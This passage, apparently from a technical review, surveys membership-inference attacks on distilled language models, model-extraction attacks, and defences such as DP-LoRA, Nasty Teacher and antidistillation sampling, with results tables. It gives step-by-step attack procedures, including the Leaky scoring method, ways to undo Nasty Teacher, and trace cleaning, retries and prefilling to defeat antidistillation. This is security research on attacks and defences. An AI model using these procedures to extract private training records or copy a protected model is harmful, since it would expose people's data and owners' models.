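In all three studies, the student trained on the same texts or source sentences as its teacher. The studies are therefore useful for comparing distillation with fine-tuning, but they don't test how well distillation protects private records that the student never sees. An exact-match test can also miss a record that still affects the student's probabilities.

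### Attacks on the teacher's private records

*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* trained teacher models on 5,500 private instruction records and student models on a separate 5,500. It tested six distillation methods with seven membership attacks and measured attack success mainly by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

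The AUC of the strongest attack on each distillation method ranged from 0.64 to 0.83. But distillation removed most of the leakage that the attacks could exploit at a low false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the seven attacks identified on average 18% of the members from the GPT-2 teacher and 37% from the OPT teacher. Against their students, the averages were about 1.6% and 1.8%. The study did not measure success separately for each record or plant canaries, so the most exposed records may have been protected less, as some were in the 2023 tests on classifiers.

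The attacks became more successful as the student trained on a larger share of its own generated text. When that share rose from 0% to 100%, the best attack's AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.76 for a GPT-2 student and from 0.76 to 0.83 for an OPT student. Smaller students leaked less but also performed worse.

Membership inference and memorisation tests gave different results about which records were at risk. Membership inference attacks reached an AUC close to 0.90 on creative writing and brainstorming records, but stayed below 0.60 on classification and questions about a supplied passage. The student models nevertheless reproduced more text verbatim from the classification and question records. A low score on one test is therefore poor evidence that the other would also be low.

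Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, report that attacks had similar overall accuracy against teachers and students, but that students protected members less well. They also report that their five modified distillation methods reduced this vulnerability.

### When the teacher sees a private answer

On-policy distillation can also leak records on which neither model trains directly. In recent versions, the teacher receives a reference answer that the student never sees. For example, a hospital might give the teacher confidential notes on a case but give the student only the case description. The student attempts an answer, and the teacher's probabilities steer the student towards answers consistent with the notes.

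*DemoPSD* (2026) describes how the hidden answer can affect the student, citing a proof by Yang and colleagues. The teacher's probabilities depend on information the student lacks, so the student cannot match them exactly. Early in training, most updates improve the student's general ability. Once the student is close to the teacher's average behaviour, the remaining updates depend more on the individual answers, and the student begins to encode links between prompts and their hidden answers.

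Lu and colleagues tested whether an outsider can tell if a particular record was used in distillation. The private records, each a prompt and a reference answer, belong to the organisation that distils the model. The attacker already has a candidate record. They can sample text from the student and look up the probability it assigns to any token, but cannot see its parameters or training texts. They also know the teacher, the student's starting model and the training settings, and have other data from the same source as the private records.

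The attack, called Leaky, works as follows.

1. Distil eight reference models on other data, without the candidate record.
2. Give the target the prompt and the reference answer, and have it write eight texts.
3. For each token of these texts, look up its log-probability under the target and under each reference model, using only the prompt and the text so far.
4. Subtract the highest of the eight reference values from the target's value. Call the difference d.
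5. Average the following score over the tokens of each text, then over the eight texts.

score = max(d, 0) − 0.04 · max(−d, 0)

Suppose the target gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the highest reference probability is 0.4. Then d is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the token adds 0.41. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, d is −0.51 and the token subtracts only 0.02.

Comparing with the highest reference value filters out improvements that any model would get from training on similar records. In one mathematics test, the target gave a higher probability than all eight reference models on only 7% of tokens, but about 83% of the tokens with the largest leads came from members. The target can lead by chance on a record it has not trained on. If all nine models' log-probabilities are independent draws from one normal distribution, the average lead is about 4% of the average shortfall, so negative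 differences get a weight of 0.04.

Lu and colleagues attacked five student models in each of three subjects, using 512 members and 512 non-members each time. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the five students. In the text-only version, the attacker sees only the target's most likely next token, not its probabilities.

| Subject | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Text-only: AUC | Text-only: TPR at 1% FPR |
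|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.83–0.93 | 21–58% | 0.73–0.81 | 15–31% |
| Medical questions | 0.83–0.97 | 35–74% | 0.69–0.85 | 19–39% |
| Programming | 0.84–0.90 | 27–58% | 0.66–0.79 | 8–41% |

Hiding the probabilities therefore does not stop the attack, although the text-only version needs thousands of queries per record. The strong version also relies on good reference data. When the mathematics reference models were trained on a different public dataset, the AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.88. The experiment used only 512 non-members, which is too few to measure success reliably at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It also did not use canaries.

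The attacks' success depended heavily on which text they scored. On one mathematics student, the loss on the reference answer gave an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing. LiRA with the eight reference models reached 0.66 on the same answer and 0.85 on text sampled from the student, while Leaky reached 0.92.

Using a copy of the student's starting model as the teacher reduced the leak but did not remove it. After 100 training steps, the AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.88 for a larger external teacher.

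### The effect and cost of LoRA and DP-LoRA

Lu and colleagues tested two defences on their smallest Qwen3 student. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, which limits how much the model can change. DP-LoRA trains these matrices with DP-SGD, here with ε set to about 8. They trained new reference models with each defence, so the attack was adapted to that defence. The gain is the improvement in test score over the student before distillation.

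| Subject and training | Gain in test score (points) | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all parameters | 5.00 | 0.92 | 41.8% |
| Mathematics, LoRA | 2.50 | 0.65 | 9.8% |
| Mathematics, DP-LoRA | 1.67 | 0.49 | 1.4% |
| Medical questions, all parameters | 3.98 | 0.97 | 74.0% |
| Medical questions, LoRA | 2.46 | 0.79 | 26.8% |
| Medical questions, DP-LoRA | 0.04 | 0.50 | 2.3% |
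| Programming, all parameters | 0.57 | 0.85 | 43.4% |
| Programming, LoRA | 0.14 | 0.66 | 14.6% |
| Programming, DP-LoRA | 0.07 | 0.51 | 2.7% |

LoRA lost between 38% and 75% of the gain from distillation and still left a clear leak. DP-LoRA reduced the attack's performance to about chance, but lost almost all the benefit in medicine and programming. Its mathematics gain of 1.67 points looks better, but is only four more correct answers out of 240, from 30 questions with eight attempts at each.

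The formal guarantee is also weak, because Lu and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of training records, and it should be well below that. The evidence for DP-LoRA is therefore that this attack failed, even with fewer reference models or a different weight for negative differences. This is better evidence than a test with an unadapted attack, but it does not cover stronger attacks or the most exposed record.

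### How far to trust a failed attack

Membership inference on language models often fails for reasons unrelated to any defence. The best attacks need many reference models, which are too expensive to train at commercial scale. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to test LiRA with enough reference models. When the target model was trained once on a dataset of the recommended size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. It also varied irregularly with model size, from 0.55 to 0.70.

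More passes over the data made the attack stronger. With the same total computation, the attack on one small model had an AUC of 0.62 after one pass over a full dataset and 0.74 after two passes over half of it. The students in *Leaky Students* made about four passes over their records in medicine and eight in mathematics and programming. Weak attacks on models that saw each text once are therefore little reassurance about a student distilled with several passes over a small private set.

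Attacks without reference models are weaker still. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on models whose training data is public. They matched members and non-members for features such as vocabulary, text quality and date, and removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. The best attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of these, also among the simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with how well the text compresses.

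Poorly matched data can also make an attack look successful. If the members are old articles and the non-members are new ones, an attack can detect the date instead of membership. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes benchmarks on which a classifier that only counted words separated the two groups almost perfectly without using the model. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some attacks shifted by as much as 0.42. *CheckMIABench* (2026) calls correct evaluation on pretrained language models notoriously difficult.

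Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily LiRA detected a text and how easily an attacker could extract it. An owner who wants evidence that distillation protected private records therefore needs both a membership test and an extraction test. The membership test should use reference models distilled the same way as the student, and should score text the student generates as well as the records themselves.

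## Do regularisation and distillation stop a model from being copied?

The defences discussed so far protect people's records in the training data, and a method that stops membership inference may do nothing to stop an attacker from copying the model. Distillation is an unlikely defence against copying, because attackers use it to make the copy.

### How an attacker makes a copy

A typical attack on a classifier has three steps.

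1. Collect or generate inputs, such as public photographs of the things the classifier recognises.
2. Send them to the service and store its answers.
3. Train a new network to give the same answers.

The third step is distillation, with the service as the teacher. An owner might distil a student to protect private records, as in DMP, and then sell access to it. The student answers queries like any other model, so an attacker can distil a copy from it.

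Attackers try to use few queries, since each one costs money and may attract attention. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) simulated an attacker who had the CIFAR-10 training images without their labels. Training only on 250 images and the target's answers for them produced a copy with 53.4% test accuracy. Using the same answers with MixMatch, which also learns from the unlabelled images, raised this to 88.0%. With 4,000 answers, MixMatch reached 93.3%, against 95.75% for the target. MixMatch relies heavily on regularisation and data augmentation, so these techniques also help attackers copy models.

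The method also worked on a much larger target, a network trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker queried the network with about 130,000 public photographs and trained a copy on its answers. The correct class was among the copy's top five predictions 86.2% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a network trained in the same way on the photographs' original labels.

### Copying accuracy and copying behaviour

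A copy's accuracy on the task and its fidelity to the target differ when the target makes mistakes. If the target misclassifies a hairless cat as a dog, an accurate copy would label it a cat and a faithful copy would label it a dog. Someone who wants to run a rival service needs accuracy, while fidelity is more useful for preparing further attacks, such as adversarial examples or membership inference.

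Training a copy on a target model's answers limits how closely it can match the target, because the result also depends on the random starting parameters and the order of the data. On Fashion-MNIST, where the networks were about 90% accurate, copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images. Fixing both sources of randomness raised this only to 93.7%. On images made of random pixels, agreement was about 60%.

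Attackers who need an exact match can try to calculate the weights. Many networks are built from units that output max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. For example, the network f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x − 4) + 1 has one input and one such unit. Its output is 1 up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who finds the bend and measures the slope on each side can write down 6 · max(0, x − 2) + 1, which has different weights but gives the same output for every x.

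Jagielski and colleagues used this idea to recover networks with one hidden layer. They searched along lines through the input space for bends, calculated each unit's weights from the change in slope, and then solved for the last layer. The attack needs high-precision raw scores. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) extended the approach to deeper networks by recovering their layers one at a time.

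### Why protecting records does not protect the model

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cats from 10,000 photographs. To protect each photograph, it should behave almost as it would have if that photograph had been left out of training. Someone copying the model wants what the photographs have in common, which does not depend on any one of them. A model could therefore reveal nothing about individual photographs and still be easy to copy.

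Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one training record, and that limit also applies to anything computed from the model, including a stolen copy. The copy is therefore as safe for the people in the data as the original, but it may also be as useful to the thief as the original.

Preventing membership inference can also conflict with preventing extraction. An overfitted network's answers depend partly on records it has memorised, so they are hard to reproduce without those records. Regularisation reduces this dependence, which may make the network easier to copy.

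### What ML-Doctor measured

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *ML-DOCTOR*, tested membership inference and model stealing, their name for extraction, on the same models. They also tested model inversion and attribute inference, which predicts traits unrelated to the model's task. They trained 20 target models, using five network designs on each of four image datasets: Fashion-MNIST, CelebA and UTKFace (both photographs of faces), and STL10 (animals and vehicles). For stealing, the attacker knew the target's design, queried the target with similar images and trained a copy on the probabilities it returned. Liu and colleagues measured success mainly by how often the copy and the target agreed on test images, a form of fidelity.

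They then trained one of the designs, a small network, with DP-SGD. In the table, the attacker has only black-box access and images from the same source as the training data.

| Dataset and ε | Target's test accuracy: no defence | DP-SGD | Membership inference accuracy: no defence | DP-SGD | Stealing, agreement: no defence | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 5.1 | 70.6% | 65.4% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 90.3% |
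| Fashion-MNIST, 8.4 | 90.3% | 83.0% | 55.9% | 50.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| STL10, 8.8 | 51.6% | 34.7% | 77.4% | 50.1% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| UTKFace, 9.6 | 81.8% | 69.8% | 62.6% | 50.0% | 90.7% | 84.5% |

DP-SGD reduced this membership attack to guessing on every dataset, but its effect on model stealing was inconsistent. It made the CelebA model easier to copy and left the Fashion-MNIST model about as easy to copy as before. On STL10 and UTKFace, the copy agreed with the original less often, but the original also lost 17 and 12 points of accuracy, respectively, which made it less worth stealing.

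Liu and colleagues tested distillation by training a smaller network on a mixture of a larger one's soft labels, at a temperature of 20, and the original labels. Membership inference fell from 68.2% to 61.6% on STL10 and from 64.2% to 58.1% on UTKFace. Agreement between the target and its stolen copy hardly changed, going from 58.9% to 61.8% on STL10, from 92.7% to 91.8% on UTKFace and from 93.2% to 94.0% on Fashion-MNIST. This is what we would expect if an attacker can distil the smaller network again.

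### Are the two risks opposites?

Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.821 between the success of membership inference and the success of model stealing across their undefended models. They attribute this to overfitting, which helps membership inference and hinders stealing, and warn that regularisation makes a model easier to steal because it reduces overfitting.

The correlation compares models trained on different datasets, which weakens it as evidence. The gap between training and test accuracy was 8 to 12 points on Fashion-MNIST and 41 to 48 points on STL10, so much of the pattern may come from the datasets. The attacker also had fewer images to query with on STL10. Liu and colleagues split each dataset into four equal parts and used one as the attacker's queries, which gives about 17,500 images for Fashion-MNIST but only 3,250 for STL10.

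Agreement is also naturally lower on hard data. Two networks trained separately on the same Fashion-MNIST images already disagree on some test images, and would probably disagree far more often on a task where each is right only half the time. Low agreement on STL10 may therefore reflect arbitrary mistakes that an attacker has no reason to copy.

A fairer comparison keeps the dataset fixed and varies the length of training. Liu and colleagues did this on UTKFace and CelebA, and found that between 10 and 100 passes over the data, membership inference became more successful and model stealing became less successful. Stopping early would therefore protect the training records but make copying somewhat easier. DP-SGD had the same trade-off on CelebA, but it reduced both risks on UTKFace and STL10. Liu and colleagues did not directly compare regularisers such as dropout or strong augmentation,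 so their warning about regularisation is an inference from their results on overfitting.

The conflict matters most to owners when a defence has no guarantee. Wang and Luan (2026) point out in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that a successful copy helps an attacker then recover training data. A regulariser that makes copying easier could therefore undo some of its own privacy benefit.

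### Nasty Teacher

Since ordinary privacy defences leave the model's function open to copying, some researchers have designed training methods to prevent it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, proposed Nasty Teacher, a network that classifies as well as a normal one but gives soft labels that mislead any student. The owner first trains a normal network A and freezes it. The owner then trains the network for release, T, to minimise

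L = CE(T, y) − ω · τ² · KL(T_τ ‖ A_τ)

CE is the usual classification loss against the correct label y. KL measures how far T's probabilities are from A's when both use the temperature τ, and ω sets the weight of this term. Because of the minus sign, training pushes T's probabilities away from A's, while the CE term keeps the correct class the most probable. For CIFAR-100, Ma and colleagues set τ to 20 and ω to 0.005.

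For a photograph of a dog, a normal network might give "dog" nearly all the probability and "cat" most of the rest. A nasty one might give "ship" almost as much probability as "dog", and "cat" close to none. The top answer is still right, but a student that imitates all the probabilities learns a false resemblance between dogs and ships.

On CIFAR-100, a standard network was 77.44% accurate and its nasty version 77.42%. ShuffleNetV2, a small student, reached 71.17% when trained on the true labels alone, 74.24% with help from the normal teacher and 64.49% with the nasty one. MobileNetV2, another small student, reached only 3.45% with the nasty teacher. Even a student the same size as the teacher scored 2.6 points lower with the nasty teacher than when trained alone.

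These figures apply to a copier who has the labelled training data and uses the teacher only to gain a few extra points of accuracy. That copier could train a model without the teacher. Someone without labels is a more serious threat, and could still find a copy with 64% accuracy valuable. Ma and colleagues also tested data-free distillation, in which the student sees none of the training images. The nasty teacher cut the student's accuracy from 92.49% to 86.15% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.06% to 65.67% on CIFAR-100, which still leaves a usable copy.

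### Undoing the defence

Ma and colleagues varied the student's temperature from 1 to 20 and found that the defence always held. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, went higher, to 50 and above, and mixed the result with the correct label:

target = (1 − α) · y + α · softmax(z/τ)

Here z is the nasty teacher's list of raw scores, and α sets how much weight the teacher gets. Suppose the scores for a photograph of a dog are 40 for "dog", 38 for "ship", 20 for "cat" and 0 for "car". At a temperature of 4, the probabilities are 0.62, 0.38, 0.004 and almost zero, so the student learns that the picture looks a lot like a ship. At 50 they become 0.32, 0.31, 0.22 and 0.15. With α at 0.5, the final target is 0.66 for "dog", 0.16 for "ship", 0.11 for "cat" and 0.07 for "car". "Ship" is now far below "dog", and the student can again learn that a dog is more like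 a cat than a car.

Their other attack trains a series of networks with the Nasty Teacher loss, each trained to diverge from the one before. The networks have different false peaks, so averaging their scores cancels many of these peaks. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the divergence from the original normal teacher from 14.6 to 5.8.

The table shows the students' test accuracy when the teacher was a ResNet-18, a standard image network. Tiny ImageNet is a harder dataset with more classes.

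| Dataset and student | True labels only | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty teacher, high temperature | Nasty teacher, series of networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, plain network | 58.38% | 62.35% | 58.62% | 61.21% | 61.31% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 68.90% | 72.75% | 3.15% | 71.01% | 71.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43% | 74.43% | 63.67% | 74.04% | 75.23% |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 55.69% | 61.00% | 0.85% | 56.28% | 61.01% |
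| Tiny ImageNet, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.30% | 63.45% | 23.78% | 60.46% | 62.09% |

Jandial and colleagues report gains of up to 68.63 points over ordinary distillation from the nasty teacher. Most of that gain makes up for a failed training run, which any attacker would notice. Measured against the more useful baseline of a student trained on true labels alone, the high-temperature attack recovered 55% to 87% of the normal teacher's benefit on CIFAR-100 but only about a tenth or less on Tiny ImageNet. The attack using a series of networks recovered more than half in every case.

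Each network in the series trains on the true labels and, in the main experiments, is as large as the teacher, so an attacker with the resources to train the series could probably train a good model without stealing one. The high-temperature attack takes little computation. It also worked when the attacker had the CIFAR-100 images but not their labels, which is closer to real theft. ShuffleNetV2 then reached 74.17% accuracy, compared with 71.43% when trained on the true labels alone.

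Jandial and colleagues also proposed a stronger defence, which releases one of the networks from their series instead of the original nasty teacher. On CIFAR-10, it cut ShuffleNetV2's accuracy from 79.73% to 73.23% and lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1.3 points. But they compared the two defences using ordinary distillation and reported no test of the new one against their own attacks, so its evidence has the same gap as the original's.

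### When the service returns only labels

Nasty Teacher changes the model's output probabilities but keeps the predicted class correct. If the service returns only that class, an attacker never sees the changed probabilities and can train on the labels as they would on human-written ones.

Hiding the probabilities slows a copier down, since each answer then carries less information. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the loss is modest for someone with plenty of images, since the normal teacher's soft labels raised ShuffleNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 3 points compared with correct hard labels. Jagielski and colleagues list several extraction attacks that need only labels, including the substitute-model attack that defeated defensive distillation. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) even cites attacks that calculate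 a model's weights from predicted classes, without seeing scores.

### Newer training-time defences

*MISLEADER*, by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), simulates a copier during training, much as adversarial regularisation simulates a membership attacker. The owner alternates between training a replacement for the original model and training the simulated copier.

1. The simulated copier takes several steps to match the replacement's answers on cropped, distorted and recoloured training images.
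2. The replacement takes one step to match the original model on ordinary images and to differ from the copier on the altered ones.

The owner repeats this with several network designs and answers each query with the average of the resulting models' probabilities. Each replacement model is distilled from the original, so the owner is using distillation to defend against distillation. Cheng and colleagues report that the method keeps the model useful and resists extraction. Unlike many earlier defences, it doesn't assume that a thief's queries look unusual.

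Their threat model includes attackers with their own images and attackers who generate queries, but both kinds train a copy directly on the answers they receive. An attacker who knew the method could query mainly with ordinary, unaltered images, on which the replacement is trained to answer like the original. They could also correct the probabilities before training the copy, as Jandial and colleagues did, or use only the top class. Resistance to an attacker who trains directly on the answers is little evidence of resistance to these other attacks.

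*ADS-C* (2026) proposes changing a classifier's outputs instead of its training. It objects that training-time defences require the owner to retrain the model with the original data, which may be impossible for a large deployed system. It also notes that attackers can learn to reverse output changes that are a fixed function of the input. The nasty teacher's distortions are fixed in this sense too, since the same image always gets the same misleading soft label.

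TraintoDefend, a recent defence, changes the training objective so that a network's units have similar weights. This makes it hard for an attacker calculating the weights to tell which unit caused each bend in the network's output. *Breaking TraintoDefend* describes it as the only defence researchers still believed effective against this kind of extraction. An earlier defence, rounding the outputs, had already failed when attackers measured slopes over longer intervals. The paper presents an attack built specifically to defeat TraintoDefend, which assumes that the attacker knows the defence but has no access to the parameters or training data. The attack broke TraintoDefend by querying the model and sorting the measured bends into clusters to allow for the similarity between units.

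## Can a language model's answers be made useless for distillation?

Nasty Teacher distorts a classifier's probabilities, but a copier can train on a language model's text alone. To spoil that training, the provider has to change the words that users read.

### Why providers hide their models' reasoning

Many recent language models write out long chains of intermediate steps, called reasoning traces, before they answer. A student trained on traces can learn how to break a problem down as well as what the answer is. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The model solved 3.4% of the test problems after training on only questions and final answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on traces from commercial models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6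 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview).

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a statement called "Detecting and preventing distillation attacks". *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) cites it when noting that copiers have used carefully designed prompts, either to draw out particular abilities or to cover a broad range of tasks. The paper adds that large providers describe such copying as theft of intellectual property and as a risk to national security, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards. Also in February 2026, OpenAI alleged in a memorandum to a US congressional committee that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had sent queries through third parties to avoid detection. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's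 researchers had rebutted earlier allegations of copying.

Providers already limit how much each customer can query, watch for groups of coordinated accounts, and forbid distillation in their terms of service. Many have also stopped giving out token probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces. Libon and colleagues report, based on leaked source code, that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code silently adds made-up tool definitions to some requests.

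Summaries make it harder for honest users to check how a model reached its answer, so researchers have looked for ways to release reasoning traces that people can use but that are of little use for training student models.

### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how a model picks each next token. The provider does not know which model a copier will train, so it uses its own small model, the proxy student, as a stand-in.

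1. Before serving any users, compute the gradient g of the proxy's loss on a task the provider wants to protect, such as a mathematics benchmark. Moving the proxy's parameters along g makes it worse at that task.
2. At each step of an answer, run the proxy and a second copy whose parameters have moved a small distance ε along g. For every candidate token x, compute Δ(x) = [log p(x; moved proxy) − log p(x; proxy)] / ε.
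3. Draw the next token with a probability proportional to exp(log p_T(x)/τ + λ · Δ(x)), where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Δ measures harm because training on a token moves the proxy's parameters in a direction that makes that token more likely. If a step that makes the proxy worse at mathematics also makes x more likely, training on x makes the proxy slightly worse at mathematics. Two runs of the proxy give Δ for the whole vocabulary, whereas a direct calculation would need a separate gradient for every token.

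Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and λ · Δ is −1, 0.5 and 1 respectively. At a temperature of 1, the adjusted probabilities are 0.22, 0.50 and 0.28, so the most harmful token becomes more likely than the token the teacher ranked first. If the teacher's probabilities are instead 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the same adjustment only lowers the first token to 0.90. The defence therefore changes the probabilities most where the teacher spreads them more evenly.

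Savani and colleagues defended a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and distilled it into Llama-3.2-3B. The proxy came from a different model family, Qwen, so the experiment tests whether the defence also works against a student the provider did not anticipate. On GSM8K, the defended teacher still solved 70% of the problems, and training on its traces left the student less accurate than it was before distillation. Raising the teacher's temperature also makes its traces less useful for distillation, but the student's accuracy fell as low only when the teacher's had dropped to 20%.

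DOGe, another defence from 2025, changes the model itself. Allouah and colleagues say they train only the teacher's final layer, aiming to push its probabilities as far as possible from those of a proxy student. This adds no computation per token, but it alters every answer for all users, and the provider has to retrain the layer to adjust the defence's strength.

### A student that weights its training data

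The original test of antidistillation sampling assumed a passive student, who asks each question once and trains on all the answers equally. Allouah and colleagues instead treat distillation as a game. The provider chooses a model to release, which must stay close to the original model, and the student then decides how much weight to give each released trace. Both choices depend on v, the value of a trace to the student. The researchers use gradients to estimate v as how much a small training step on the trace would lower the student's loss on other problems.

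The student's best response is to weight each trace in proportion to exp(η · v), where v is the trace's value and η sets how selective the student is. The experiments used η = 0.5, which gives a trace 7.4 times the weight of one whose value is 4 points lower. The provider's best response is to multiply each trace's original probability by exp(−λ · v). Antidistillation sampling approximates this token by token.

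Because estimating gradients during generation is expensive, they also derived a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts. It treats an output as valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than the proxy does, and draws tokens with a probability proportional to

p_T(x)^(1−γ) · p_S(x)^γ

where p_S is the proxy student's probability and γ sets the strength. If the teacher gives two tokens 0.7 and 0.3 and the proxy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, then at γ = 0.65 the teacher's favourite drops to 0.35. The provider needs one extra run of the small model per token and no gradients.

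The table gives accuracies for the same teacher and student models that Savani and colleagues used. MATH is a harder set of competition problems.

| Dataset and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
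| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

Weighting the traces does not help the student when the teacher is undefended, so the gains from weighting against defended teachers come from undoing the defence. This works because some defended traces still contain sound working throughout, while others collapse into one word repeated to the end, and the adaptive student largely ignores the collapsed ones.

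On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling appears to lower the student's accuracy by 23 points and the teacher's by 5. Against the adaptive student, both lose 5 points. Product-of-Experts does slightly better, lowering the student's accuracy by 7 points and the teacher's by 6. The MATH results are less informative because a student trained only on questions and final answers already reached 11%, and training on undefended traces added just 4 points.

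This student is also weaker than an adaptive copier, who could choose the questions, repeat them and clean up the traces. Allouah and colleagues therefore call the student's accuracy a lower bound on what a defence leaks.

### Cleaning the traces and asking again

Libon and colleagues tested some of those other steps. They argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it states how many queries the attacker can make, how many distinct prompts they have, and what the service lets them send and see. Work the attacker does afterwards on their own computers doesn't count against these limits, because the provider cannot restrict it.

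A re-evaluation of one such defence kept the original GSM8K set-up, with 5,231 training problems, and covered only settings in which the teacher still solved at least 70% of problems. In one trace, the teacher correctly works out that Larry spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then prints "xD" line after line. A short program can delete such repetition without extra queries or any knowledge of the defence. Training on the cleaned traces raised the student's accuracy above its undistilled level at every setting, whereas the original evaluation had found it below that level at the defence's stronger settings.

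The copier can also ask again when an answer is wrong. With twice as many queries as problems, about 10,500, the student almost fully recovered at the three weakest settings. Libon and colleagues justify this budget by comparing the copier with an honest user. If each attempt succeeded 70% of the time, a user who needs a correct answer would make about 1.4 attempts on average, and in practice some problems need many more. A stronger defence gives worse answers, so honest users and copiers both have reason to make more attempts. A copier allowed as many attempts as an honest user recovered nearly everything at the stronger settings too.

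Some services let the user write the first words of the model's reply. Starting every reply with the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about 5 more points, and with enough queries it recovered almost completely at all of these settings. The opening word makes the teacher's predictions of the next tokens more certain, so the defence has fewer uncertain tokens to change. DeepSeek offers this feature, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

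### Further training after the copy

A serious copier will probably keep training the student after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues tested this by adding a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its correct answers more likely. They used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. All three hurt the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students distilled at the two weaker settings were almost as accurate as one trained on clean traces, and more accurate than a model that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting, which made the teacher nearly useless, did lasting harm to the student.

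Their other experiments suggest why. Distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve when given many attempts, even where it barely improved the first attempt. Reinforcement learning then made the successful attempts common. A damaged trace may still show the student an approach it would not have tried, and later training can remove the nonsense learned along with it.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the protection that comes from showing only summaries of a model's reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues found that the summaries and final answers of current commercial models contain enough information to approximately reconstruct the reasoning. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on these reconstructions gained about as much as those trained on full traces. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics,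 so the size of the effect in a large commercial copy is unknown.

### Rewording, shortening and poisoning answers

A provider can also edit the finished answer without changing how the model generates it. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine such defences against a passive copier who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a larger teacher model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The table gives the strongest setting of each type, and its last column gives the teacher's own mathematics score after the defence has edited its answers.

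| Defence | Student: mathematics | Student: programming | Student: conversation (out of 10) | Teacher: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Paraphrase the answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| Give wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Cut answers at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Remove the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

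Removing the reasoning was the only defence that clearly hurt the student, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang concludes that an edit that preserves an answer's correctness and meaning also preserves its value for training. No defence made much difference in programming, perhaps because the finished code already contains the solution. The programming test has 164 problems, so the apparent gain from 91.5% to 93.9% is four problems.

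Jiang compared each student with one trained on undefended answers, without subtracting what the student knew before distillation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was a capable model before distillation, so a small fall may mean that it had little to learn from the teacher, not that the defence failed. The teacher's fall to 12.6% is odd, because deleting the working from a finished solution should not change whether the final answer is right. The editing step probably lost or damaged many answers. If so, the harm to both users and the student is larger than it would be at a service that hides the reasoning and returns the answer intact.

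### Misleading only suspected copiers

The defences above change answers for everyone. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, propose changing them only for users whom a detector has flagged. Earlier work had found that small models gain much of their reasoning ability by imitating a teacher's style, so they make that style harder to learn from. A flagged user gets correct answers in one of four manners:

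- a stream of informal thinking
- a digression about an unrelated subject before the solution
- a wrong approach that the model then abandons
- dense technical jargon

A secret random choice selects the style for each request, so a copier cannot easily learn to recognise one pattern.

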